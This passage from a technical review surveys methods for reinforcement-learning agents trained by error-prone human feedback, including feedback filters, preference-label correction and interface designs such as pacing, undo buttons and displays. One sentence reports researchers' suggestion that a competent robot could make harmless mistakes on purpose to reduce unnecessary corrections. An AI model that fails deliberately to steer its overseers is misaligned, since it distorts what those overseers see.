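The formula can do worse before the agent first succeeds. On the cup-grasping grid, the highest total so far might be −10, from an episode in which the gripper grasped at once and missed. The teacher rightly punished that grasp, but trust in the punishment is 0 because the grasp occurred in the best episode so far. That is low enough for REPaIR to invert the punishment at any of the thresholds. A later successful episode with a total of 97 would raise trust to about 0.88 if the lowest stored total is −25. But REPaIR recalculates trust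 in a signal only at the end of an episode in which the same combination occurs again.

### What REPaIR gained and lost

In the bin-filling simulation, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues varied the share of states that received correct feedback from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 percentage points, and chose those states at random. Feedback was always wrong in the other states, so the errors were systematic and repetition alone could not have corrected them. Each setting had 30 trials of 100 episodes.

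The researchers gave every learner with REPaIR the same trust setting, 0.8, and compared each one with the same learner without REPaIR at ten trust settings. The table shows how many of those ten did significantly worse than the version with REPaIR, then how many did significantly better.

| States with correct feedback | Control sharing | Action biasing | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 5 / 4 |
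| 20% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 1 | 6 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
| 80% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 2 |
| 100% | 3 / 5 | 1 / 6 | 6 / 3 |

REPaIR helped most when over half of the feedback was wrong. When all of it was correct, control sharing with REPaIR performed worse than in half of the unfiltered settings, and action biasing with REPaIR performed worse than in six of the ten. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues explain that an agent can make the most of perfect feedback if it fully trusts its teacher. Inverted criticism of small detours may also have hurt performance.

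Advise seems to do better in the last row, but five of its ten settings have C below 0.5, which makes the agent do the opposite of what the teacher says. With perfect feedback, REPaIR beat six of the ten settings, probably including those five. If so, three of the five sensible settings did better without REPaIR.

The filter also rarely recovered useful information from wrong signals. When every signal is wrong, inverting them all would give the agent perfect feedback. Yet the paper reports that REPaIR outperformed Q-learning without a teacher only when at least 60% of the states had correct feedback, or 80% for control sharing. REPaIR therefore seems to protect the agent from a bad teacher more than it helps the agent learn from one.

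Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also tested REPaIR with Advise on the robot that had to grasp a cup. They ran each version five times for 40 episodes and measured the area under its learning curve, which is larger when the robot earns more reward.

| Version | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|
| Advise with REPaIR | 1,788 |
| Advise, C = 0.8 | 1,680 |
| Advise, C = 0.2 | 1,027 |

The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The feedback also came from the object-recognition program and its camera, not from a person. LUNAA learned well from people's advice and compares episode totals in a similar way, but it never inverts advice, so its success provides little evidence about inversion, REPaIR's riskiest step.

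### CANDERE-COACH: starting from a few correct labels

CANDERE-COACH repairs feedback for an agent that has no task reward. It adds a filter to Deep COACH, which learned badly on its own from a limited number of unreliable signals. The filter is a small neural network classifier that takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that the correct feedback is "good". Li and colleagues first train it on a small set of correct labels.

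The agent then stores the teacher's signals and draws a batch of them at each learning step. For each signal, the classifier calculates a loss, which is −log of the probability it gave to that signal. If it gave "good" a probability of 0.9, a "good" signal has a loss of 0.11 and a "bad" signal has a loss of 2.30. A large loss means the signal contradicts what the classifier has learned so far.

Neural networks tend to learn the consistent pattern in a set of labels before they memorise the exceptions, so correct labels tend to have small losses early in training. Li and colleagues use this to filter the teacher's signals. If 30% of the signals are wrong, the filter keeps the 70% with the smallest losses. It then flips some of the signals with the largest losses, a step they call active relabelling.

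In a batch of 256 signals, for example, about 179 are correct and 77 are wrong. The filter keeps the 179 with the smallest losses. Suppose it flips the 46 with the largest losses and drops the other 31. If the classifier ranks every signal correctly, the agent trains on 225 signals, all correct. The agent's policy and the classifier both train on the repaired batch, which lets the classifier adapt as the agent reaches new states.

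Li and colleagues tested the method with limited feedback in the same three tasks they had used for Deep COACH, running each setting ten times.

| Task | 30% of feedback wrong | 40% of feedback wrong | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Learned well | Learned, but unstably | 20 at 30%, 25 at 40% |
| Door Key | Beat Deep COACH | Beat Deep COACH | 12 |
| Lunar Lander | Beat the others, which stayed below the passing score of 200 | Did best, but ended below 200 | 150 |

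CANDERE-COACH did significantly better than Deep COACH in all six cases, even when Deep COACH started with the same clean labels. Without flipping, CANDERE-COACH still beat Deep COACH in Cart Pole, but had almost no advantage in Door Key and did worse in Lunar Lander.

Versions with parts removed needed more clean labels in Cart Pole, between 25 and 40 depending on the error rate and how well the agent had to perform. They needed more because a smaller share of the signals left after filtering was correct. With 30% errors, 70% of signals are correct before filtering. A classifier that trained on 25 clean labels and then stayed fixed left that share at around 70%, while one that kept learning during the task raised it to about 95% with the same 25 labels. If the remaining errors were random, the agent would then need only about a fifth as many signals as at 70%.

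A poorly trained filter can be worse than none. In Cart Pole, with unlimited feedback and 40% errors, Deep COACH eventually performed almost perfectly without a filter. CANDERE-COACH, which filters feedback with a classifier, learned faster when the classifier had 30 clean labels, but performed very poorly when it had too few to select correct signals.

The filter doesn't depend on COACH, and Li and colleagues also added it to Deep TAMER. The resulting algorithm, CANDERE-TAMER, learned Cart Pole when 30% of the feedback was wrong, while Deep TAMER did badly. At 40%, CANDERE-TAMER did much worse but still better than Deep TAMER.

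### What the filter has to know in advance

An expert policy supplied the twenty labels, which are few compared with the budget of 1,000 signals. For Cart Pole, Li and colleagues sampled states from across the task and labelled the expert's action "good" and the alternative "bad". A non-expert teacher could not easily do this, and a designer who could might prefer to teach the agent directly.

When Li and colleagues also added errors to the starting labels, the method still worked at error rates of 10% and 20%, though less well than with clean labels. At 30%, it began to break down. This is a problem if the starting labels come from a non-expert's own feedback.

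The method also requires the teacher's error rate. If a designer sets it to 30% for a teacher who is wrong only 10% of the time, the filter rejects 30% of each batch. At least two thirds of the rejected signals are then correct, and the method may flip many of them. The experiments avoided this problem because the simulated teacher made random errors at a known rate. Li and colleagues left testing with people to future work.

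### RIME: filtering comparisons

The same idea works for preferences. Algorithms that learn from them usually train a reward model, which predicts how much the teacher likes each moment of behaviour. The difference in predicted reward between two recordings gives the probability that the teacher will prefer one to the other. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses that probability to look for wrong answers.

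Suppose the largest loss on any trusted answer in the last update was ρ = 0.5. The model then gave each trusted answer a probability of at least e^−0.5, or 0.61. If it is equally good at judging the next comparison, a wrong answer there can have a probability of at most 0.39, which means a loss of at least 0.93. RIME approximates this limit and adds some tolerance:

$$\tau = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t\,s$$

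Here α is 0.5, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and β_t falls from 3 to 1 during training. RIME keeps answers whose loss is below τ. If s is 0.5, τ falls from 2.44 to 1.44. RIME then keeps any answer with a predicted probability above about 9% at first, and above about 24% later. The looser early threshold protects correct answers about unfamiliar behaviour. RIME flips an answer only if its predicted probability is below 1 in 1,000.

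This rule needs neither clean labels nor a known error rate. RIME instead assumes that most answers are right and that the wrong ones don't form a pattern the reward model could learn. Because the filter relies on the reward model from the start, Cheng and colleagues train the model before the teacher answers any questions. They train it to predict how unfamiliar each state is, the same measure that guides the agent's first exploration.

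RIME clearly beat PEBBLE, the algorithm it builds on, on average in five of six simulated robot tasks with error rates of up to 30%, and matched it in the sixth. It still needed more feedback as errors increased. The table gives results for a walking robot, scored out of about 1,000, and for an arm that presses a button, scored by its success rate.

| Task | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, twice the answers | PEBBLE in the last setting |
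|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 | 431 |
| Pressing a button | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% | 22.0% |

If the amount of feedback needed grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², raising the error rate e from 10% to 30% should require four times as many answers, so it is not surprising that doubling them recovered only part of the loss.

Rejecting answers mattered more than flipping them. In the walking task with 30% errors, the full method scored 741, compared with 693 without flipping, 492 without the rejection rule and 457 without the early training.

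Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with people. Five students with no background in robotics compared recordings of the one-legged Hopper robot, knowing only that it should learn to do backflips. They gave 100 answers, nearly 40% of which conflicted with a reward function that experts had written for the task. RIME used these answers to train the robot to do consecutive backflips, and it significantly outperformed PEBBLE.

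The error rate is much higher than the 12.8% measured for experts who compared recordings of the Hopper, although those experts were judging forward movement. If the errors were random, each answer would carry about 0.03 bits and all 100 would carry less than 3 bits, which seems far too little to specify a backflip. So the students were probably wrong mostly about pairs that were nearly equal, where mistakes do little harm. Some of their "errors" may also have been reasonable opinions that differed from the experts' formula.

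### RoDiF: letting comparisons outvote each other

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) tolerates wrong comparisons without identifying them. The robots use diffusion policies, which refine random numbers step by step into a movement. RoDiF adjusts these policies from preferences without learning a reward.

Each comparison divides all possible policies into those that agree with it and those that don't. RoDiF accepts a policy that agrees with at least a fraction 1 − γ of the comparisons, where γ is an upper estimate of the error rate. If it required agreement with every comparison, one wrong answer would rule out the policy the teacher wants. In practice, RoDiF uses a smooth version of the 1 − γ rule.

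With γ = 0.3, a policy must agree with at least 70 out of 100 comparisons. If 20 comparisons are wrong, the right policy still passes because it agrees with the other 80, but if 40 are wrong, it fails. Setting γ very high isn't safe either, because at γ = 0.8 a policy needs only 20 agreements, so even correct comparisons rule out very little. In a test with 20% errors, Vatsa and colleagues also found that RoDiF needed γ to match or slightly exceed the true error rate and became too lenient at 0.8. The estimate of the error rate doesn't have to be exact, though, since they used a fixed γ of 0.45 for three of their five tasks.

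In one task, a simulated arm could pass obstacles on either side, and the preferences favoured the left. Before training, the arm passed on the left in 20% of attempts. After training with RoDiF, it did so in 88% of attempts when all the preferences were correct, 86% when 20% of them were wrong and 84% when 30% were wrong. With SimPO, a method without this protection, the rate fell from 43% to 9% when 20% of the preferences were wrong. RoDiF's gains were smaller in harder tasks. In a block-sorting task, it raised the share of attempts that followed the preferred order from 23% to 38% with correct preferences, and to 33% when 30% were wrong.

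The errors in Vatsa and colleagues' study were probably easier to outvote than a person's would be, because they were random. A program paired every recording of the preferred behaviour with every recording of the alternatives, then flipped some of the answers at random. With ten recordings of each kind and 20% errors, a recording of the preferred behaviour would still be rated better in about eight of its ten pairs, whereas a person who misjudged that recording might get all ten wrong.

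### Combining imperfect corrections with an imperfect reward

REPaIR assumes that the task reward is right, so it can mistake good advice for an error. For example, a teacher might punish the direct route to the cup to protect the vase, which the designer left out of the task reward. Because that route has the highest total reward, REPaIR sets its trust in the punishment to 0 and turns the punishment into praise.

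Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, treat both sources as fallible. Their algorithm, ICoPro, shows the teacher short recordings, and the teacher can name a better action for a moment in each. The agent also receives a proxy reward, a rough approximation of what the designer wants. For a state s in which the teacher named action a_L, the agent minimises a *margin loss*:

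$$\max_a\,[\,Q(s,a) + l(a_L,a)\,] - Q(s,a_L)$$

The term l is 0 for the teacher's action and a fixed margin for every other action. The loss is zero only when the teacher's action is worth more than all the others by at least that margin.

Suppose moving east is worth 89 and moving north is worth 70.2, but the teacher wrongly names north. With a margin of 1, the loss is 89 + 1 − 70.2, or 19.8, and training reduces it by raising the value of north and lowering that of east. Meanwhile, ordinary reinforcement learning on the proxy reward pulls north back towards 70.2 and east back towards 89. Neither the correction nor the reward alone determines the final values, and a wrong correction has less effect where the reward clearly contradicts it.

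Combining a proxy reward with a teacher's corrections works if the two are wrong in different places, as Jiang and colleagues expect. In their Atari experiments, the teacher was a partly trained program that labelled at most 1% of the agent's steps. In Boxing, the teacher scored 66. An agent with only the proxy reward scored 2, and the better of two methods that used only the corrections scored 25. ICoPro, which uses both, scored 62.

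Jiang and colleagues then replaced some of the corrections with random actions in Boxing, another Atari game and a driving task. ICoPro performed well when less than 25% of the corrections were random. When half were random, it still significantly outperformed the teachers.

Jiang and colleagues also trained agents with 500 corrections from people. In Pong, ICoPro scored 7.8, while an agent that only imitated the corrections scored −11.3. In the driving task, ICoPro crashed in 22% of episodes and the imitation-only agent in 41%. These results suggest that the proxy reward also helps with real corrections. But they did not measure how many corrections were wrong, and the imitation-only agent may have done badly only because 500 examples were too few.

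### When the unusual signal is the correct one

A filter that detects contradictions can also reject rare but correct feedback. Suppose moving east is right on most squares of the grid, but on one square it would knock over a lamp. The teacher praises "east" everywhere else and punishes it there. If the classifier has learned to predict praise for "east" with a probability of 0.95, the correct "bad" has a loss of 3.0, the same as an accidental "bad" on any other square.

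CANDERE-COACH would then probably flip the warning and train its classifier on the flipped label, making it even more likely to flip the next one. The agent has no task reward to reveal the mistake. A clean label from the square with the lamp could prevent this, but the designer would have to know that the square was special.

RIME's early tolerance for unfamiliar behaviour should reduce the risk, but it shrinks during training, so it gives less protection to a warning that first comes late. The algorithm in Ni and Lai's *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), designed to withstand deliberate sabotage, has a similar trade-off. It gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood features, because a wrong answer does the most damage there, but this also reduces the influence of a correct answer about something new.

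Filters can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping wrong answers that look plausible. If the reward model gives both recordings the same chance of winning, either answer has a loss of 0.69, so the filter can't detect most of the mistakes of a person who errs mainly on such pairs. But a correct answer that contradicts a confident, mistaken prediction has a large loss, so the filter rejects it.

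Two of CANDERE-COACH's developers later tested how well RIME handles errors that depend on what the teacher sees. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated teachers that made mistakes when two recordings were similar, when the robot's joint forces differed greatly between them, or when the reward model's predictions were uncertain. They tested error rates from 10% to 40% and ran each setting five times.

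Some of these errors damaged RIME's learning significantly more than random ones. In most settings, methods without a filter did better than RIME. But the effect varied with the task. Errors that depended on joint forces harmed RIME less than random errors in a walking task. In a running task, they were about as damaging as random errors at rates of 10% and 20%, and more damaging at 30% and 40%.

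Given these results, it is risky to choose a filter using only tests with random errors. The results don't establish that filters fail with people, because the teachers were again programs whose error patterns the researchers had chosen. The students who judged backflips probably made many of their mistakes on similar recordings, and RIME still beat PEBBLE with their answers. But that was one task with five people, and a backflip may contain few rare situations in which a single correct warning matters.

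## Helping teachers make fewer mistakes

A filter acts only after the teacher has sent a signal. Designers can also try to prevent errors by changing how fast the agent moves, which buttons the teacher has, what the teacher can see and when the agent asks for feedback. Most of these changes require more time or attention from the teacher.

### Slowing down where the agent is unsure

Suppose a teacher needs 0.8 seconds to judge a move and press a key. If the gripper moves every half second, the key press arrives after the next move has begun, and the agent may apply the feedback to the wrong move. Slowing the gripper to one move every two seconds gives the teacher enough time to respond, but 100 moves then take 200 seconds instead of 50.

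Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, tried to spend the extra time only where it would help. Their agent was a virtual dog that followed commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". Sixty people taught it with reward and punishment. From this feedback, the dog estimated the probability p(a) that each action was the right one, and it measured its uncertainty by the entropy of those probabilities:

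$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

In one version, the time between moves was

$$T = \theta_f + (\theta_s - \theta_f)\,H$$

where θ_f is the shortest interval and θ_s sets how much the dog slows down. The table uses 0.5 and 2 seconds, the fastest and slowest speeds in a preliminary test, for a dog that is choosing between two moves.

| Probabilities of the two moves | Entropy H | Time between moves |
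|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 1.5 s |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 1.0 s |
| 99% and 1% | 0.06 | 0.6 s |

The adaptive dog outperformed dogs with fixed speeds on several measures, and people gave it more explicit feedback where it was unsure. According to GeekWire's *Virtual robot dog software*, the adaptive dog had the best overall results for training accuracy and training time. But Peng and colleagues set out to improve training time, the number of actions, the amount of explicit feedback and how reliably the dog learned. They did not set out to increase the share of correct signals. The dog may have learned better because people gave more feedback, even if they made just as many mistakes.

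The method also relies on the agent's confidence. If false signals have made the dog 99% sure of a wrong move, it will make that move at nearly full speed, which leaves the teacher little time to object. Slowing down should reduce late and missing signals, but it can't help a teacher who has misunderstood the task.

Teachers may also dislike waiting. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* compared four ways for an agent to respond to advice in tasks where it could see only part of its surroundings. The main influences on teachers' satisfaction included how quickly the agent responded, whether it obeyed, how reliably it responded and how much instruction it needed. But the paper recommends a short delay before the agent responds.

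### Pauses and an undo button

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an agent that pauses at every step so that the teacher can respond. If the agent waits for an answer, the feedback can't arrive late. They also report that less enthusiastic users need longer to decide, so a fixed pause may be too short for some people. But pausing is slow, since two extra seconds per decision adds about 33 minutes over 1,000 decisions. Pausing also doesn't guarantee an answer, as the Pac-Man volunteers' silences showed.

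A pause also can't stop someone from hitting the wrong key. An undo button would let the teacher withdraw the mistaken signal, which is better than pressing the opposite key. Suppose the agent uses Advise with C = 0.8, and the teacher accidentally presses "bad" for a good move. The probability that the move is good falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Pressing "good" then only brings it back to 0.5, but if the teacher withdraws the mistaken signal first, the same press raises it to 0.8. Undoing would help even more with agents that store signals and train on them repeatedly, because pressing the opposite key leaves the mistake in memory.

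Tests of such a button with human teachers are hard to find. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a related experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, in which the agent tried to undo its last action whenever the teacher punished it. Teachers could see that their criticism had worked, which encouraged them to criticise more, and the agent performed well with less feedback. This might help when teachers praise too much. But if a teacher said "bad" by mistake, the gripper would reverse a good move.

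### Giving different messages different buttons

Thomaz and Breazeal found that a separate button for encouragement can keep some encouragement out of the evaluations. A separate channel for guidance could also help people who use praise to comment on what the agent should do next. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe interfaces where the teacher points to an object the agent should move towards. In one study, this kind of guidance worked best when it was the only feedback, and it reduced the amount of feedback needed. But the agent must already know which actions will take it to the object.

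Extra buttons create more chances to press the wrong one. They also work only if teachers know which message they mean to send, but someone who praises a clumsy robot may be both judging and encouraging it.

Another option is to ask teachers for advice instead of verdicts, since advice was far more accurate in the valley trial. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) compared an agent that took verbal advice with one that learned through Policy Shaping. The advised agent could learn faster with less instruction. Participants also found it less frustrating and saw more clearly and immediately how it used what they said.

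Seeing their advice take effect immediately might help people catch their own slips. If a teacher says "west" instead of "east" and the gripper immediately goes west, the mistake is obvious. After a mistaken "bad", the teacher may see no effect until the gripper returns to the same square. The reported results cover learning and the teachers' experience, but not whether people made fewer mistakes.

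### Showing what the robot is trying to do

A teacher can understand the task perfectly and still misread the robot. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether displays could prevent this. Twelve people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair by physically correcting its movements, under three conditions:

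- They could only watch the arm.
- A screen showed the points the arm had learned to reach, in green where the robot was confident and red where it was not.
- An augmented-reality headset showed the points in the workspace, and a wristband squeezed when the arm approached a point it was unsure about.

Without a display, people misread which chair leg the robot was working on 35% of the time. They might push the arm towards the right-hand leg while it was trying to pick up the left-hand one. With either display, they always identified the leg correctly. The robot also learned to place the legs more accurately with the displays, and did best with the headset and wristband. Everyone tried all three conditions in a balanced order, so practice is unlikely to explain the differences. But the headset and wristband were tested together, so we can't tell which helped.

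The displays corrected mistakes about the robot's intention, but they would help less with mistakes about the task. In the sorting experiment by Scherf and colleagues, if a display had shown that the robot was about to put a heavy blue object in the orange box, people who sorted by colour might just have "corrected" it sooner. Showing them the outcome would probably help more, since people in that experiment hesitated over the box once they could see the results.

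A display can also falsely reassure teachers. Habibian and colleagues trained several neural networks on the same corrections and treated disagreement between them as uncertainty. If a teacher keeps making the same wrong correction, all the networks can learn it and agree, and the point on the screen will turn green.

More information also takes more effort to process. Habibian and colleagues cite research in which denser displays improved people's awareness of the situation but increased their mental workload.

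### When a display leads to worse teaching

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) found in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* that showing teachers what a learner expects can help or harm, depending on what the learner is able to learn. They asked 87 people online to teach a virtual character, by showing it examples, to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. People first taught without any response from the character, then taught again while the character moved towards the bin it expected before seeing each answer.

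| What the character was like at the start | Effect of showing its guesses on how well it learned |
|---|---|
| It strongly favoured the nearest bin | Better |
| It had no preference between rules | No significant difference |
| It could not take shape into account | Worse |

When the character favoured the nearest bin, people could see from its wrong guesses that it needed more examples from the outer ring. They responded the same way when it couldn't take shape into account, giving more examples overall and spending longer trying to teach a rule it couldn't learn. But the display did eventually give them a more accurate idea of how little the character had understood.

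Everyone taught without the guesses first, so practice could have contributed to the improvement. But practice alone would not explain why one kind of character did worse. Displaying guesses might work better alongside a plain statement of what the learner can perceive. Such a statement could also have helped the people who wanted to give a map to a cleaning robot that couldn't use one.

Huang and colleagues then tested a real robot with 17 students. The robot turned its head towards the bin it expected, but nobody told the students what this meant. Nine worked it out, and the robot learned more from them when it used its gaze. The other eight thought it was looking at where the object had come from or nodding to show that it understood, and its gaze did not improve their teaching.

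The robot turned its head more slowly when it was less confident, but almost nobody noticed. Peng and colleagues' dog may therefore have benefited mainly from giving people more time, rather than from letting them see its uncertainty. But a dog's walking speed is probably easier to notice than the speed of a robot's head.

### A robot's record and the way it moves

People's past experience with a robot may affect how closely they watch it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. They set the robot to fail in either 25% or 75% of its 64 attempts unless someone corrected it. They told participants that the robot was learning, but it followed a fixed plan, so the experiment measured the quality of the corrections and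 not their effect on learning.

| | Robot set to fail 75% of the time | Robot set to fail 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes people corrected unnecessarily | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Failures among uncorrected attempts, as published | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Failures among uncorrected attempts, calculated from the first two rows | about 26% | about 1% |

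Wang and colleagues report that people overlooked more failures by the weaker robot than by the competent one. They had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the competent robot. They suggest that people gave the weaker robot the benefit of the doubt and held the competent one to a higher standard.

But the published figures are inconsistent. The weaker robot would have failed in 48 attempts and succeeded in 16. By the first two rows, people would have missed about 5.4 of those failures and left about 15.7 of the successes alone, so roughly 26% of the uncorrected attempts would have been failures, not the published 4.1%. Swapping the two robots' labels in the first two rows gives 8.5% for the weaker robot and 3.7% for the better one. These are close to the published 7.1% and 4.1% if the labels on those percentages are swapped too. A consistent swap of labels throughout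 this part of the results would therefore explain the mismatch, and would mean that people did overlook more failures by the better robot.

The direction of the effect is therefore uncertain. Wang and colleagues suggest that a competent robot could occasionally make harmless mistakes on purpose to reduce unnecessary corrections, but if the labels were swapped, this could increase them.

The robot's style of motion did not significantly affect how accurately people judged when to intervene. Some participants saw *legible* motion, which exaggerates the robot's path to reveal its goal early. Others saw short, efficient paths or paths that initially pointed towards the wrong goal. With legible and efficient motion, people let the robot complete at least 84% of its path on average before correcting it, and by then its goal was probably clear in either case. Each group had only ten people, so the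 study could have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

Wang and colleagues argue that designers should worry more about missed corrections than unnecessary ones. If a robot treats silence as approval, a missed correction teaches it that a failure was a success, whereas an unnecessary correction can still show it a valid way to do the task. Participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, so letting teachers practice before the robot starts learning might help.

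### Why teachers change their approach

Teachers may change their goals during a session. Hilpert and colleagues developed a framework called TOSS to describe these choices of goal, using 204 answers from people who watched robots early, midway and late in training.

| Part of TOSS | What it describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What prompts the teacher to respond | A repeated failure, one strange movement, an improvement |
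| Objective | What the teacher wants to change | How the robot moves, whether it succeeds, what it knows |
| Signal | How the teacher responds | Feedback, advice, a demonstration, information, deliberate silence |
| Strategy | The teacher's overall approach | Guide the robot, redesign it, change the task, leave it alone |

The framework helps explain why the same action can get different feedback at different times. Early on, a teacher might press "good" when the gripper reaches the cup by a long route, because that is an improvement. Once the gripper reaches the cup reliably, the teacher may care more about efficiency and press "bad" for the same route. The trigger and the objective have both changed, but an agent that averages the two signals will treat them as contradictory.

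Teachers may also change strategy when feedback seems to have stopped working. Some participants in Hilpert and colleagues' study wanted to add sensors to the robot or remove vases from the room. The researchers therefore recommend interfaces that let people switch between guiding the robot, giving it information and changing the task. A simpler addition might be a button that teachers could press when they start judging more strictly, so that the agent doesn't average old praise with new criticism.

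These remedies are still untested. The participants never saw a robot respond to their teaching, so people teaching a live robot may also change their approach for other reasons.

### Asking for feedback or waiting for it

An agent can ask for feedback at chosen moments or let the teacher decide when to give it. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in virtual reality. Participants sorted objects in a simulated workshop for up to 15 minutes while a robot delivered and collected crates. They used a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to answer whether the robot had kept "sufficient distance" from people and other robots. One group could open the question whenever they wanted, and the other received it after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt.

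| | Volunteered feedback | Requested feedback |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 23 | 21 |
| Average signals per person | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Average share positive | 78% | 93% |
| Approximate negative signals per person | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Asking people for feedback produced more of it, without a clear increase in mental workload or in the time spent on each answer. But volunteered feedback was a much better match for how safe people later said they had felt, although the size of this advantage is uncertain. People who volunteered feedback gave about twice as many negative signals, despite giving fewer signals overall. They could respond as soon as a robot came too close, whereas the requests arrived just after a successful delivery.

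The requested answers weren't necessarily wrong. The robots stopped automatically when they came within a metre of anyone, so the distance was arguably always "sufficient", even if it felt uncomfortable. Coroiu and colleagues also didn't train a robot with the feedback, so their experiment can't show which method would lead to better learning.

Another drawback of relying on volunteers is that some people never respond. The researchers excluded four people who gave no feedback. If all four were in the volunteered group, as seems likely, about 15% of that group never responded.

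The experiment was also too short to show whether frequent requests eventually tire people and lead to more mistakes. Suppose 100 requests produce answers that are wrong 20% of the time. If errors are random and the number of signals needed grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate, doubling the requests helps only if e stays below about 29%. At 30%, the 200 answers would be slightly less useful than the original 100.

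Requests can also irritate teachers before tiring them. Huang and colleagues cite research in which teachers felt frustrated and disengaged when a robot's questions took away their control of the lesson. Asking less often would help, but Habibian and colleagues point out that it also gives teachers fewer chances to see what the robot has learned.

The choice of question also affects how often teachers make mistakes. An agent that asks only about its most uncertain choices may pick options that people also find hard to tell apart. Habibian and colleagues describe methods that instead favour questions with clear differences between the options. The agent may in theory learn less from each answer, but the teacher is more likely to answer correctly.

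### Instruction and practice

Instruction is the most direct way to correct ignorance, but designers can't assume that people have understood what they were taught. Peng and colleagues gave participants a tutorial on rewarding and punishing the dog, tested them in the same environment, and excluded the 11.3% who failed. That makes the experiment cleaner, but a household robot may have to learn from people like those who were excluded.

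Teaching people the task is also different from teaching them how to train an agent. The students who judged actions in the valley trial already knew the best solution, so practice with the controls might have helped them more than learning about the task, especially if they could see which action each press had affected. Instructions can also make feedback worse, as one set of instructions about silence did in the Pac-Man study.

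More specific guidance may work better. Habibian and colleagues cite experiments by Sena and Howard in which telling people when, where and how to give demonstrations made their teaching more focused and less mentally demanding. A short explanation of the robot's gaze might also have helped the eight students who misunderstood it.

A practice round with known answers could also show what kind of help a teacher needs. If they answer correctly when the agent waits but make mistakes when it keeps moving, slowing the agent down should help. If they make the same mistake even with unlimited time, they need a better explanation of the task.
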